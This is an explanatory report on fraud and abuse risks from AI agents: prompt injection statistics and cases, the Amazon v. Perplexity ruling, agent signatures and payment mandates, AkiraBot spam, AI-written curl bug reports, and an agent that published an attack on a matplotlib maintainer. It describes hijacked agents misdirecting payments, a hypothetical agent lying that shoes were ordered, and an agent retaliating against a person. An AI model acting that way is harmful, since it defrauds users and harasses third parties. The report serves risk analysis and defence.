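The main evidence of real progress comes from tests that ran the same attacks on different models. Opus 5's July browser result was nearly nine times better than its predecessor's without safeguards, and no attack succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder called this a big deal because OpenAI had doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection. An attacker who once needed a few attempts may now need hundreds, or a tool like Shade, and many criminals will find it easier to deceive a person.

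In August, Zenity used one prepared email to get Claude to leak a user's Gmail. This demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it is a reason for caution because an attacker needs only one to work. Shade's 90.93% result shows how much a determined attacker can still achieve under favourable conditions.

The risk from a 0.5% success rate also depends on how many attacks an agent encounters. At the frequency Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent reading a hundred random web pages a day would meet an injection about every three and a half years. If each injection had a 0.5% chance of success, one would succeed about every 680 years. Across a million such agents, that would be about 1,500 hijackings a year. Most injections on the web are harmless or crude, so the true number should be lower for now. A single user could reasonably ignore this risk, but a company supplying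 a million agents would have to take it seriously.

These odds don't apply to someone whom an attacker has chosen, like the financial controllers who received the October invoices.

The success rate also gives every harmful action equal weight, whether the agent hides an email or sends money to a stranger. Anthropic reviewed the attacks that succeeded in its September browser test and found that all of them occurred in scenarios where little harm could result. A 2.6% rate is easier to accept in those scenarios than for an agent with access to a payroll.

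Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone is not enough, and recommend limiting what agents can do and preventing untrusted text from influencing which steps they take, as CaMeL does. Limiting an agent's permissions also reduces what an attacker can expect to earn. If one attempt in 200 succeeds against an agent that can spend at most $50, the attacker gains at most 25 cents per attempt on average. If the agent can pay an $88,000 invoice, the average is $440.

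## Shopping agents: who is buying, and who pays for a fraud

An online shop may not know that one of its customers is an agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, the browser whose agent Zenity hijacked with a calendar invitation. That agent, called the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, and for refusing to stop when Amazon told it to. According to Amazon, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, but Perplexity switched the feature back on and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

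### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes this description from the appeals court's opinion. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser, so the visit can look like any other to Amazon.

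Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), an article by lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini.

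Perplexity answered that none of its computers had ever connected to Amazon's. It argued that the user, if anyone, intended to enter the password-protected parts of the site, such as the checkout, because the Assistant did only what she asked. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers played an active role by directing the Assistant through those pages.

Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, claiming that it wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon described Comet as "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Shoppers who leave the browsing to an agent see fewer ads, so Amazon would have a commercial reason to keep agents out even if they were perfectly safe, which Zenity's attacks on Comet show they are not.

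On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney called it a close question but decided that Amazon would probably win, and she issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site. The injunction also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it on 16 March, the day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

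The appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes the issue as one of first impression, meaning that the court had no earlier decision to follow. The judges reasoned that only the browser fetches pages from Amazon, and that Perplexity's servers communicate with the Assistant but never with Amazon. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" the site with the Assistant's help. The Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the statute concerns access by a person, and the judges did not count a tool as a person, however advanced.

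The judges were also wary of stretching a criminal law to cover a new technology. If Perplexity had broken the law, its users might have committed a crime by helping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says that the institute and the ACLU, both civil-liberties groups, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

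In a note for retailers, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the decision an early and influential guidepost, but it is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet can keep shopping on Amazon for now, but the lawsuit can continue because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction.

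A court might decide differently about an agent that runs on its developer's servers and fetches pages from there, as ChatGPT's Deep Research did in the ShadowLeak attack. The Wilson Sonsini lawyers advise developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. Developers who follow that advice will build agents that work through the customer's browser, and shops have the most trouble noticing those agents.

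### Telling agents from people

A browser sends its name and version to every website it visits, but developers can make their software send any name. An agent can therefore identify itself as an ordinary browser, as Amazon says Comet did, and a criminal's bot can just as easily identify itself as a well-known shopping agent.

Fraud systems also check a visitor's network address, device, typing and mouse movements. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*, argues that agents destroy these clues, because an agent in a data centre has no meaningful address or device, works at machine speed, and can look like a bot attack. That is true of agents in the cloud, but Comet's requests come from the customer's usual address and computer, so they can look like the customer's own.

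A shop that blocks all traffic that looks automated will turn away real buyers who use agents, and the number of those buyers is growing. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. But if a shop admits any visitor that claims to be a popular agent, criminals will pose as one.

Banks face this problem too. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were accessing US bank accounts, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks hurrying to contain the risks. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) describes them as personal agents, so many customers had probably given them access. When someone logs in with the correct password but behaves unusually, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer has started using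 an agent or a thief has the password.

### How an agent signs its requests

Several companies want agents to use a digital signature to prove who runs them. Web Bot Auth, an emerging internet standard, uses a pair of mathematically linked long numbers called keys. The company that runs the agent keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key, at a fixed address on its website. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key.

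Suppose the agent wants to open a page at a shoe shop. The company's software uses the private key to sign a few details of the request, including the shop's web address, the current time and an expiry time shortly afterwards. It attaches the signature to the request, with a note of where to find the public key.

The shop fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the details. The check fails if anyone has changed a detail or used a different private key. The shop then checks that the signature hasn't expired and that it comes from a company the shop has decided to accept. This last check is needed because a criminal can also set up a website, publish a key and sign requests correctly.

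An impostor who copies only the agent's name has no valid signature. If he copies an entire signed request, another shop will reject it, because the signature covers the first shop's address. He could reuse it at the first shop until it expires, unless that shop accepts each signed request only once.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature and also has the agent state whether it has come to browse or to pay. According to FStech's *DBS Bank first in Asia Pacific to trial Visa's agentic commerce tools*, Visa wants approved agents to be able to pass important information to shops, whose bot detection might otherwise block the agents. Mastercard uses Web Bot Auth in its own system, Agent Pay. The network company that delivers a shop's web pages can check the signatures, so the shop doesn't have to write any code.

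With both systems, somebody has to decide which agents to approve. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. The name echoes the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to check their customers' identities. Public authorities set the principles for those checks, and private firms carry them out. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should have a similar role for agents.

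### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature is good evidence that a request came from software with access to the company's private key, but not that the user wanted the purchase. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the attacker's text changes what the model decides to buy, and the company's software signs the request as usual. The shop receives a genuine signature from a well-known agent and may trust the request more than one from an honest customer with an unusual browser.

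Attackers can also steal keys, as someone did with Cline's publishing key. A shop would then accept the thief's requests until the key's owner replaced it and the shop stopped accepting the old one.

Signing is also optional for agents. If a cloud agent sends no signature, the shop may block it as a bot, but an unsigned agent working through the customer's own browser can pass for the customer. Signatures therefore help shops admit honest agents and reject impostors that use those agents' names, but they don't expose agents that don't identify themselves.

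A shopping agent could correctly sign every request it makes and still lose its user's money to a fake shop. The Green Sheet (2026), a payments trade magazine, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fraudulent sites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. It also points out that payment companies have put far more effort into verifying agents than into verifying sellers.

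### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks published a report with principles for "trusted agentic commerce" (NatWest, 2026). Agentic commerce is the industry's name for shopping by AI agents. The banks were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary, ASB Bank.

*Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, says the banks found customers enthusiastic but worried. Customers fear an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much, or lose their money to a scam. They don't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact. The banks think the technology is advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection.

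Some agents pay by asking for the customer's card details and typing them into websites, so a hijacked agent could type them into a criminal's site. Agents may also steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

The banks want to discuss proposals with policymakers that would require companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. Shoppers and merchants would be free to choose among AI shopping services, and different systems would work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want each purchase to carry a record that investigators can check, showing what the customer asked for, what she authorized the agent to do, and what happened before and after the payment.

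The banks have their own interests here. They earn money from card payments, so they have reason to object when agents steer customers elsewhere. They also often have to refund fraud victims, and a good record would help them pass the cost to someone else. But the same record would also help customers with honest complaints. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already going ahead with the technology when the banks published their principles.

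### Payment mandates

A payment mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits, could provide part of the record the banks want. Google released a system for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to the specification on AP2's website, a payment should rest on proof of what everyone involved agreed to rather than on an interpretation of a language model's output, because the model may have misunderstood the user or made something up.

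In the first version of AP2, a user who is present at checkout approves a cart with exact items and a total price, and her device signs it. If she wants the agent to buy something when she isn't present, she signs the instruction in advance, with limits such as the kind of product, the highest price and an expiry date. A separate record shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

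The agent must not be able to sign for the shopper. If it could use her key without asking her, an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it sign a new mandate.

With Mastercard's Agent Pay, once a shop has verified the agent, the agent enters a code in the ordinary card fields at checkout instead of the card number. The code represents a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can tie to a particular agent and restrict. This addresses the banks' complaint about agents that type card details into websites, because the code is much less useful to a criminal who copies it than a reusable card number.

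Card companies are still working out what a mandate should contain. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind chip card standards, published a draft framework on 1 September and asked for comments by the end of that month. The draft concentrates on cases where a user's intent has to last for some time. In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, an American Express executive gives the example of an instruction to buy a product if it costs less than $300. Such an instruction is easy to enforce as long as the agent has found the right product.

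### A hijacked agent buys gift cards

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $100 while she is at work. The agent reads a page with hidden instructions, goes to a department store's website and spends $95 on gift cards, which the store emails to the attacker. The agent then tells her that her shoes are on the way. She discovers the fraud a week later, when the shoes haven't arrived.

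The agent's signature was valid, the store was real and the price was within the limit, but the product was wrong. If the user had signed a mandate for running shoes and the store's software had compared it with the cart, the store would have refused the sale. A card network normally receives the amount and the shop's name but not a list of the items, so a network that enforced the $100 limit would still have let the payment through.

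A mandate in ordinary language would be harder to check. Software can easily compare $95 with $100, but deciding whether trail sandals count as running shoes takes some judgement. If a language model makes that decision, an attacker can try to mislead it too. A dishonest shop could also list running shoes in the cart, so that it matches the mandate perfectly, and then send nothing.

Each party to the dispute has part of the evidence.

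| Party | What it can probably show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her instruction, and the mandate if she signed one | How the agent came to buy gift cards |
| Store | A signed request, a valid payment code, the cart and the delivery address | That she wanted gift cards |
| Bank | The amount, the store, and how the customer or agent authenticated | What she had asked for, or what was in the cart |
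| Agent's provider | The pages the agent read and the steps it took | Whether the store checked the mandate |

The provider is the most likely to be able to show that there was an attack, if it kept the logs. It also has the least reason to volunteer them, because they would show that its product failed. The user's closing note about the shoes proves that the agent was wrong but not why. To the bank, her complaint looks much like one from a customer who bought gift cards, spent them, and then denied buying them.

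The bank's own records may not be in one place either. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* describes a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud-prevention software. Half the respondents relied on five or six vendors to fight fraud, and another 16% used seven or more. One tool may check the login and another the payment, with nothing to connect the two.

A mandate considerably improves the user's position because it shows that she authorised shoes. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* gives almost the same example, in which someone asks an agent for shoes within a price range at a particular shop. Keeping the instruction lets people check later what the customer agreed to. The mandate would also show whether the store had the information it needed to refuse the gift card sale.

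### Who bears the loss under existing rules

Legislators wrote the rules on unauthorised payments for cases where a thief uses someone's card or password. In the gift card case, the user gave the agent access herself, and the attacker never had her card.

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose to unauthorised debit card payments. The limit is $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss. But the protection may not apply if she gave the card to another person who then made a payment she didn't intend. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US banks, warns that consumers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes, a reading that would save banks money if the courts accepted it.

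The exception applies to another "person", and an AI agent may not be one. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat Comet's Assistant as a person under the CFAA. Even if a court read the payment law the same way, the bank could argue that the user had given her card to the company behind the agent. She could reply that the attacker made the payment and that she had given him nothing. US rules treat a payment as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card by fraud, but this attacker only influenced software that had the card. Both arguments are reasonable, so a court would have to decide.

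For credit cards, US law limits the user's loss to $50 when the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. She authorised the agent to buy shoes, so it had no actual authority to buy gift cards. The store might argue that the agent had apparent authority because she had led the store to believe it could buy whatever it chose. That argument is plausible if the store received only a payment code, but much weaker if it also received a mandate for shoes.

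Even if the user gets her money back, somebody else bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that when a cardholder disputes a payment, the card system can reverse it and charge the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorised it. Because there was no accepted way to prove this for purchases by agents, the law firm expected merchants to keep using fraud controls that block such purchases. The department store has already emailed the gift cards to the attacker, and probably can't recover the money if he has spent them.

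In the UK and EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank can't always prove consent just by showing that someone used the right card and code. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, or more if she was grossly negligent. The bank might argue that she consented in advance to anything the agent bought for under $100, but a mandate that covered only shoes would weaken that argument.

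Many online payments there also require strong customer authentication, in which the customer confirms the payment with two kinds of proof, such as her phone and her fingerprint. Her approval must be for a specific amount and payee. This would protect her from an unknown seller or a price of $500. But the gift cards came from a department store that also sells shoes, so her phone would show a familiar name and a price of $95. If she approved, the bank would have good evidence that she had authorised the payment, even though she was wrong about what she was buying.

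UK banks must also reimburse many people, up to £85,000, when criminals trick them into making a bank transfer. *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*, by Callsign, which sells fraud detection to banks, presents this rule as a reason for banks to worry about hijacked agents. The rule doesn't cover card payments, so it wouldn't help with the gift cards. Even for a bank transfer, the bank could point out that the attacker tricked the agent and never communicated with the customer.

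The UK may change some of this. According to the timetable in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Treasury was due to respond to a consultation in the last quarter of 2026, and a decision was expected on the direction of policy for authentication and payments by agents. The financial regulator may then issue policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

The payments industry doesn't agree on how much new law it needs. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can allocate liability, but that the industry lacks practical evidence of who authorised an agent to do what. GLEIF manages a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, so it would naturally see identity as the problem. Suresh, who leads agentic commerce at the payment company Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it remains largely undecided who bears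 the loss in a dispute, even though Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched systems for agents.

Better evidence would settle the gift card case if the store had ignored a mandate. But if everyone followed the rules and the attack worked anyway, someone would still have to decide whether the user, the store, the bank or the agent's provider should pay. A company can volunteer to pay, as American Express has done by promising to cover errors by agents that use its system. "We're standing behind the agents", its executive told American Banker. American Express would still have to decide whether a successful attack counts as an agent's error.

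### Figures on fraud in agent purchases

Nobody seems to have published a fraud rate for purchases by agents, and the figures that companies quote measure other things. The American Banker opinion piece cites Visa's finding that malicious transactions by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the US. Most malicious bots are criminals' own tools rather than shoppers' agents. The piece gives no starting number, and better detection could account for some of the increase. It also mentions a rise of more than 450% in dark-web discussion of attacks on agents, but this may not reflect a similar rise in actual attacks.

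The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to the Dallas Fed. Most were about scams in which criminals used AI to deceive people, and the figures include only cases in which the victim noticed the AI. Zscaler's test with the fake licence involved no real customers.

There may simply have been few agent purchases for fraudsters to target. The consulting firm Bain surveyed more than 2,000 US consumers in 2025 and found that 10% had completed a purchase using AI and 24% felt comfortable doing so (The Paypers, *Bain & Company issues report on consumer trust in AI-driven commerce*). Some of that 10% may have used a chatbot to find a product and then paid for it themselves.

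Banks could probably produce a fraud rate if they knew which payments agents had made. When a bank refunds the $95, it is likely to record an ordinary disputed card payment unless the payment data show that an agent was involved. AP2's record for banks would show this, and the six banks want companies to disclose it for every purchase. Banks could then count agents' purchases and the disputes over them. They would still miss charges that customers never notice, such as $3 for a licence a developer didn't need.

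## Mass messages written by AI: AkiraBot and the curl bug reports

Language models have made it much easier to write to strangers, who still have to spend time reading the messages. AkiraBot, a spam program, sent messages to hundreds of thousands of small businesses. The software project curl had a similar problem with AI-written reports of security flaws, although many of the people who sent them were trying to help.

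### How AkiraBot worked

AkiraBot posted advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows on companies' websites, offering to move the sites up in search results. 404 Media's *scammers used openai to flood the web with seo spam* puts the price of this service at about $30 a month and calls it a scam. *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025 by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, traces the bot's activity back to September 2024.

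A script copied some of each website's text and gave it to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a template for a sales message. The model added a line or two about the business to the template, and the script posted the result. The program got past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated visitors, by imitating an ordinary browser or using paid solving services. It also sent its traffic through many network addresses.

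Ordinary scripts determined every step AkiraBot took, and the model only wrote the text, so AkiraBot was not an AI agent in the sense used so far. The text still mattered because its wording was different each time, and a spam filter can easily block a message once the same wording has turned up on many sites.

The messages still had to link to the service, and SentinelLABS considers the links the easiest thing to block. The operator rotated them too, but SentinelLABS lists only 34 domains. If the operator had spread 420,000 messages evenly across them, each domain would have appeared in about 12,000. A single business would see only one message, so only someone who can compare many sites, such as a company that supplies chat windows, would notice the repetition.

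SentinelLABS found more than 420,000 targeted websites in AkiraBot's logs. Files dated January 2025 list more than 80,000 websites successfully spammed and only about 11,000 failures, so dividing 80,000 by 420,000 would probably understate the program's success rate. A website counts as successfully spammed if the program posted a message there, whether or not anybody read it or bought anything.

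OpenAI disabled the account key the program used and said it would look for anything else connected with it. This inconveniences spammers, but they can open another account or run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

### What a cheap message does to the break-even rate

A sender breaks even when the profit from sales covers the cost of the messages. Suppose each sale earns $30 in profit and paying a person to write and send a tailored message costs $1. One recipient in 30 would have to buy. If a language model reduces the cost to a tenth of a cent per message, one in 30,000 is enough. Writing to 420,000 businesses would then cost $420 instead of $420,000, and 14 sales would cover it.

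When a message costs a tenth of a cent rather than $1, the sender has little reason to limit messages to businesses that might want the service, because picking them is more trouble than writing to everyone.

Suppose also that a recipient takes ten seconds to read and delete the message, and that her time is worth $36 an hour. Each message then costs her 10 cents, a hundred times what the sender spent. For the sender to find one buyer and collect $30, 30,000 recipients would lose a total of 83 hours, worth $3,000. AkiraBot probably cost more than a tenth of a cent per message to run, since its operator also had to pay for CAPTCHA solving and network addresses, but recipients would still bear most of the total cost unless the operator spent more than 10 cents per message.

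### The end of curl's paid bug reports

curl is open-source software for transferring data, and phones, cars, televisions and most online services contain it. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development.

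About 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Most of the bad reports were not obviously written by AI, though Stenberg suspected that some of them were. The slop was often confident, polite and entirely made up. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a report about a function that doesn't exist, with a fabricated record of a crash.

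Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Only one report in 20 was genuine, so the team spent at least 30 hours for each real flaw reported. Eight bad reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote, and some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

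The average award was about $1,100. A report with a 1% chance of being right could therefore earn its sender $11 on average, which is good pay for copying a chatbot's answer into a form. But Stenberg thought many senders sincerely believed they were helping, so he wasn't sure that ending the payments would stop them.

Stenberg tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

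In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February.

### How well-meaning senders overload a shared channel

People who send curl a doubtful bug report don't see how many others are doing the same. Each may reasonably think that a single report can do little harm, since it will make users safer if it's right and waste only an hour or two of somebody's time if it's wrong.

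The harm also grows suddenly once reports arrive faster than the team can handle them. Suppose a team can handle ten reports a week. It keeps up with nine, but if twelve arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week, even if no one sends more than one report. After ten weeks, a new report waits about two weeks before anyone opens it. A report of a serious flaw waits just as long unless somebody spots it in the queue.

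Economists call this congestion. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cause it in markets more generally. Agents make it easier to search, communicate and agree on contracts. That helps buyers and sellers, but it also lets everyone contact everyone else. Agents could make prices harder to compare, too. The paper leaves open whether people will be better off overall, because that depends on how these effects balance in practice.

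### Better reports, and more of them

curl had moved its security reports away from the reporting platform HackerOne when it ended the payments, but it returned in March. By then the junk had nearly disappeared, as Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote the following month. Ending the payments may have driven some of the careless senders away. But AI models also improved during those months, so the change could have happened anyway.

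Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, about double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was spending nearly all his working days on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

Accurate reports can take longer to handle than slop. A maintainer can close a report once he sees that it describes a function that doesn't exist. If a report is plausible, he has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it, find out when it entered the code and write a public warning. Stenberg says this takes hours to days, but the repair is usually quick. Several people may also run the same AI tools and report the same flaw.

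The maintainers took all of July off from security reports. Stenberg wrote on his blog that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, although he acknowledged that nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited.

The relief was temporary. In October, about ten reports arrived per day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. People who opposed AI told him to ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that they are typically correct, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months had involved AI to some extent.

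One of the discoveries, a flaw found by Anthropic, was serious enough that curl brought forward its October release to fix it. Curl rated the flaw high, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. Most of the other discoveries matter much less. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models find vulnerabilities that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use. The project can't simply dismiss these, because if it refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue, another organisation can.

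After that discovery, curl enrolled in a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Early on 5 November, the service sent a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 findings described real defects. They classed three others as not bugs and one as completely wrong. Following the advice in the wrong one would have created the vulnerability it described.

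### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which was run by an OpenClaw agent. matplotlib requires a person to take part in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, and linked to it from the code discussion (Willison, 2026).

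Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he informally estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

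It's less clear whether the agent acted on its own. It was active on the code-hosting site GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence of autonomy. The long activity suggests that software was doing the work, but a person could have sent the agent a single message telling it to retaliate and then left it running.

The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. They described the project as a social experiment and said they typically answered the agent's questions with replies like "you respond, dont ask me". They also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone. Nobody has verified this account, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part.

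After weighing the evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the post. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the agent's role as alleged.

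Shambaugh thinks the difference matters little, because someone who wanted to harass people could give a hundred agents the same task. No such campaign followed, and the agent later posted an apology. Shambaugh had the time and knowledge to defend himself, but many other targets would not.

### When an agent reads the messages

People can also have an agent read their messages, which might cost a fraction of a cent per message and save somebody ten seconds of reading. The sender then has to persuade the agent. Attackers can try to do this by hiding instructions in a message, as in the October invoices, but a seller may not need hidden instructions.

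In November 2025, Microsoft Research published *Magentic Marketplace*, an experiment in which 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 agents acting for businesses such as restaurants and home-improvement contractors. The customers, businesses and payments were all simulated. Each customer's agent knew what its user wanted, searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of their offers. The researchers measured customers' gains as the value of what they bought minus the price.

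The best models came close to the highest possible score only when the search results were ideal, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better offer.

Some sellers tried manipulation, including fake awards, invented numbers of happy customers and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of it. When sellers used prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller, freely downloadable models sent all their payments to those sellers.

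These were 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at resisting injection. But training a model to recognise attacks wouldn't necessarily stop it from favouring a fast seller, because the seller's message may be honest. If real shopping agents behave this way, sellers will have a reason to answer every request instantly, even with nothing suitable to sell, and the agents will have more offers to read. The shopper's software could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them to the model together.

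### Fees, identity checks, limits and filters

A fee shifts some of the burden of reading a message onto its sender. People have suggested that curl charge for each report and refund the money if the report is good. Stenberg agreed that this would reduce the number of reports, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money, either.

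The effect of a deposit would also depend heavily on the refund rule. If curl had charged $10 per report and refunded it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have lost $400 on its 45 findings. Only five were confirmed as vulnerabilities, though 36 of the other 40 were real bugs. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a student who had found one possible flaw might well not report it rather than risk $10. Even a tiny fee on a small business's contact form would probably drive away more customers than spammers.

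Bans failed at curl because anyone could open a new account, so identity checks would make them more effective. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make identity checks cheaper, which could make such rules more practical. A cryptographic signature can show which company runs an agent, but a private operator like MJ Rathbun's may have no company. Strict checks would also exclude honest people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they wouldn't reduce the number of messages from senders who are known and welcome, as Anthropic was.

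A rate limit works without anyone judging a sender's motives. In October, curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI. Careful contributors also have to wait, and someone with several accounts can get around the limit. Such a limit would be useless against AkiraBot, which could reach 420,000 businesses by writing to each once.

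Filters work best when bad messages share a feature that senders can't easily change. AkiraBot's links fit that description better than its wording did. curl's recent bug reports are harder to filter because most describe a real problem, and the hard part is judging how serious it is. Senders tend to exaggerate the severity, and Stenberg says researchers almost never understate it.

curl chose to share the reading instead. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The cost is that attackers can read about these flaws before a repaired version is out, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

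The change has brought in volunteers. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 21 November 2026 that curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and that many of the newcomers had used AI. He now spends more time reviewing their work. In the first week of December, curl received 25 more findings from Anthropic's scanner, all of low severity. Stenberg wrote in his letter of 5 December that the team had put them aside until after the next release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

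## What regulators ask for and what public counts record

curl's maintainers know how many of Anthropic's 45 findings were real because they checked each one. Nobody publishes a comparable count of hijacked agents. Anyone who wants one has to piece it together from news databases, vendors' figures and crime statistics, where an attempt can turn up as a loss and a real loss may not turn up at all.

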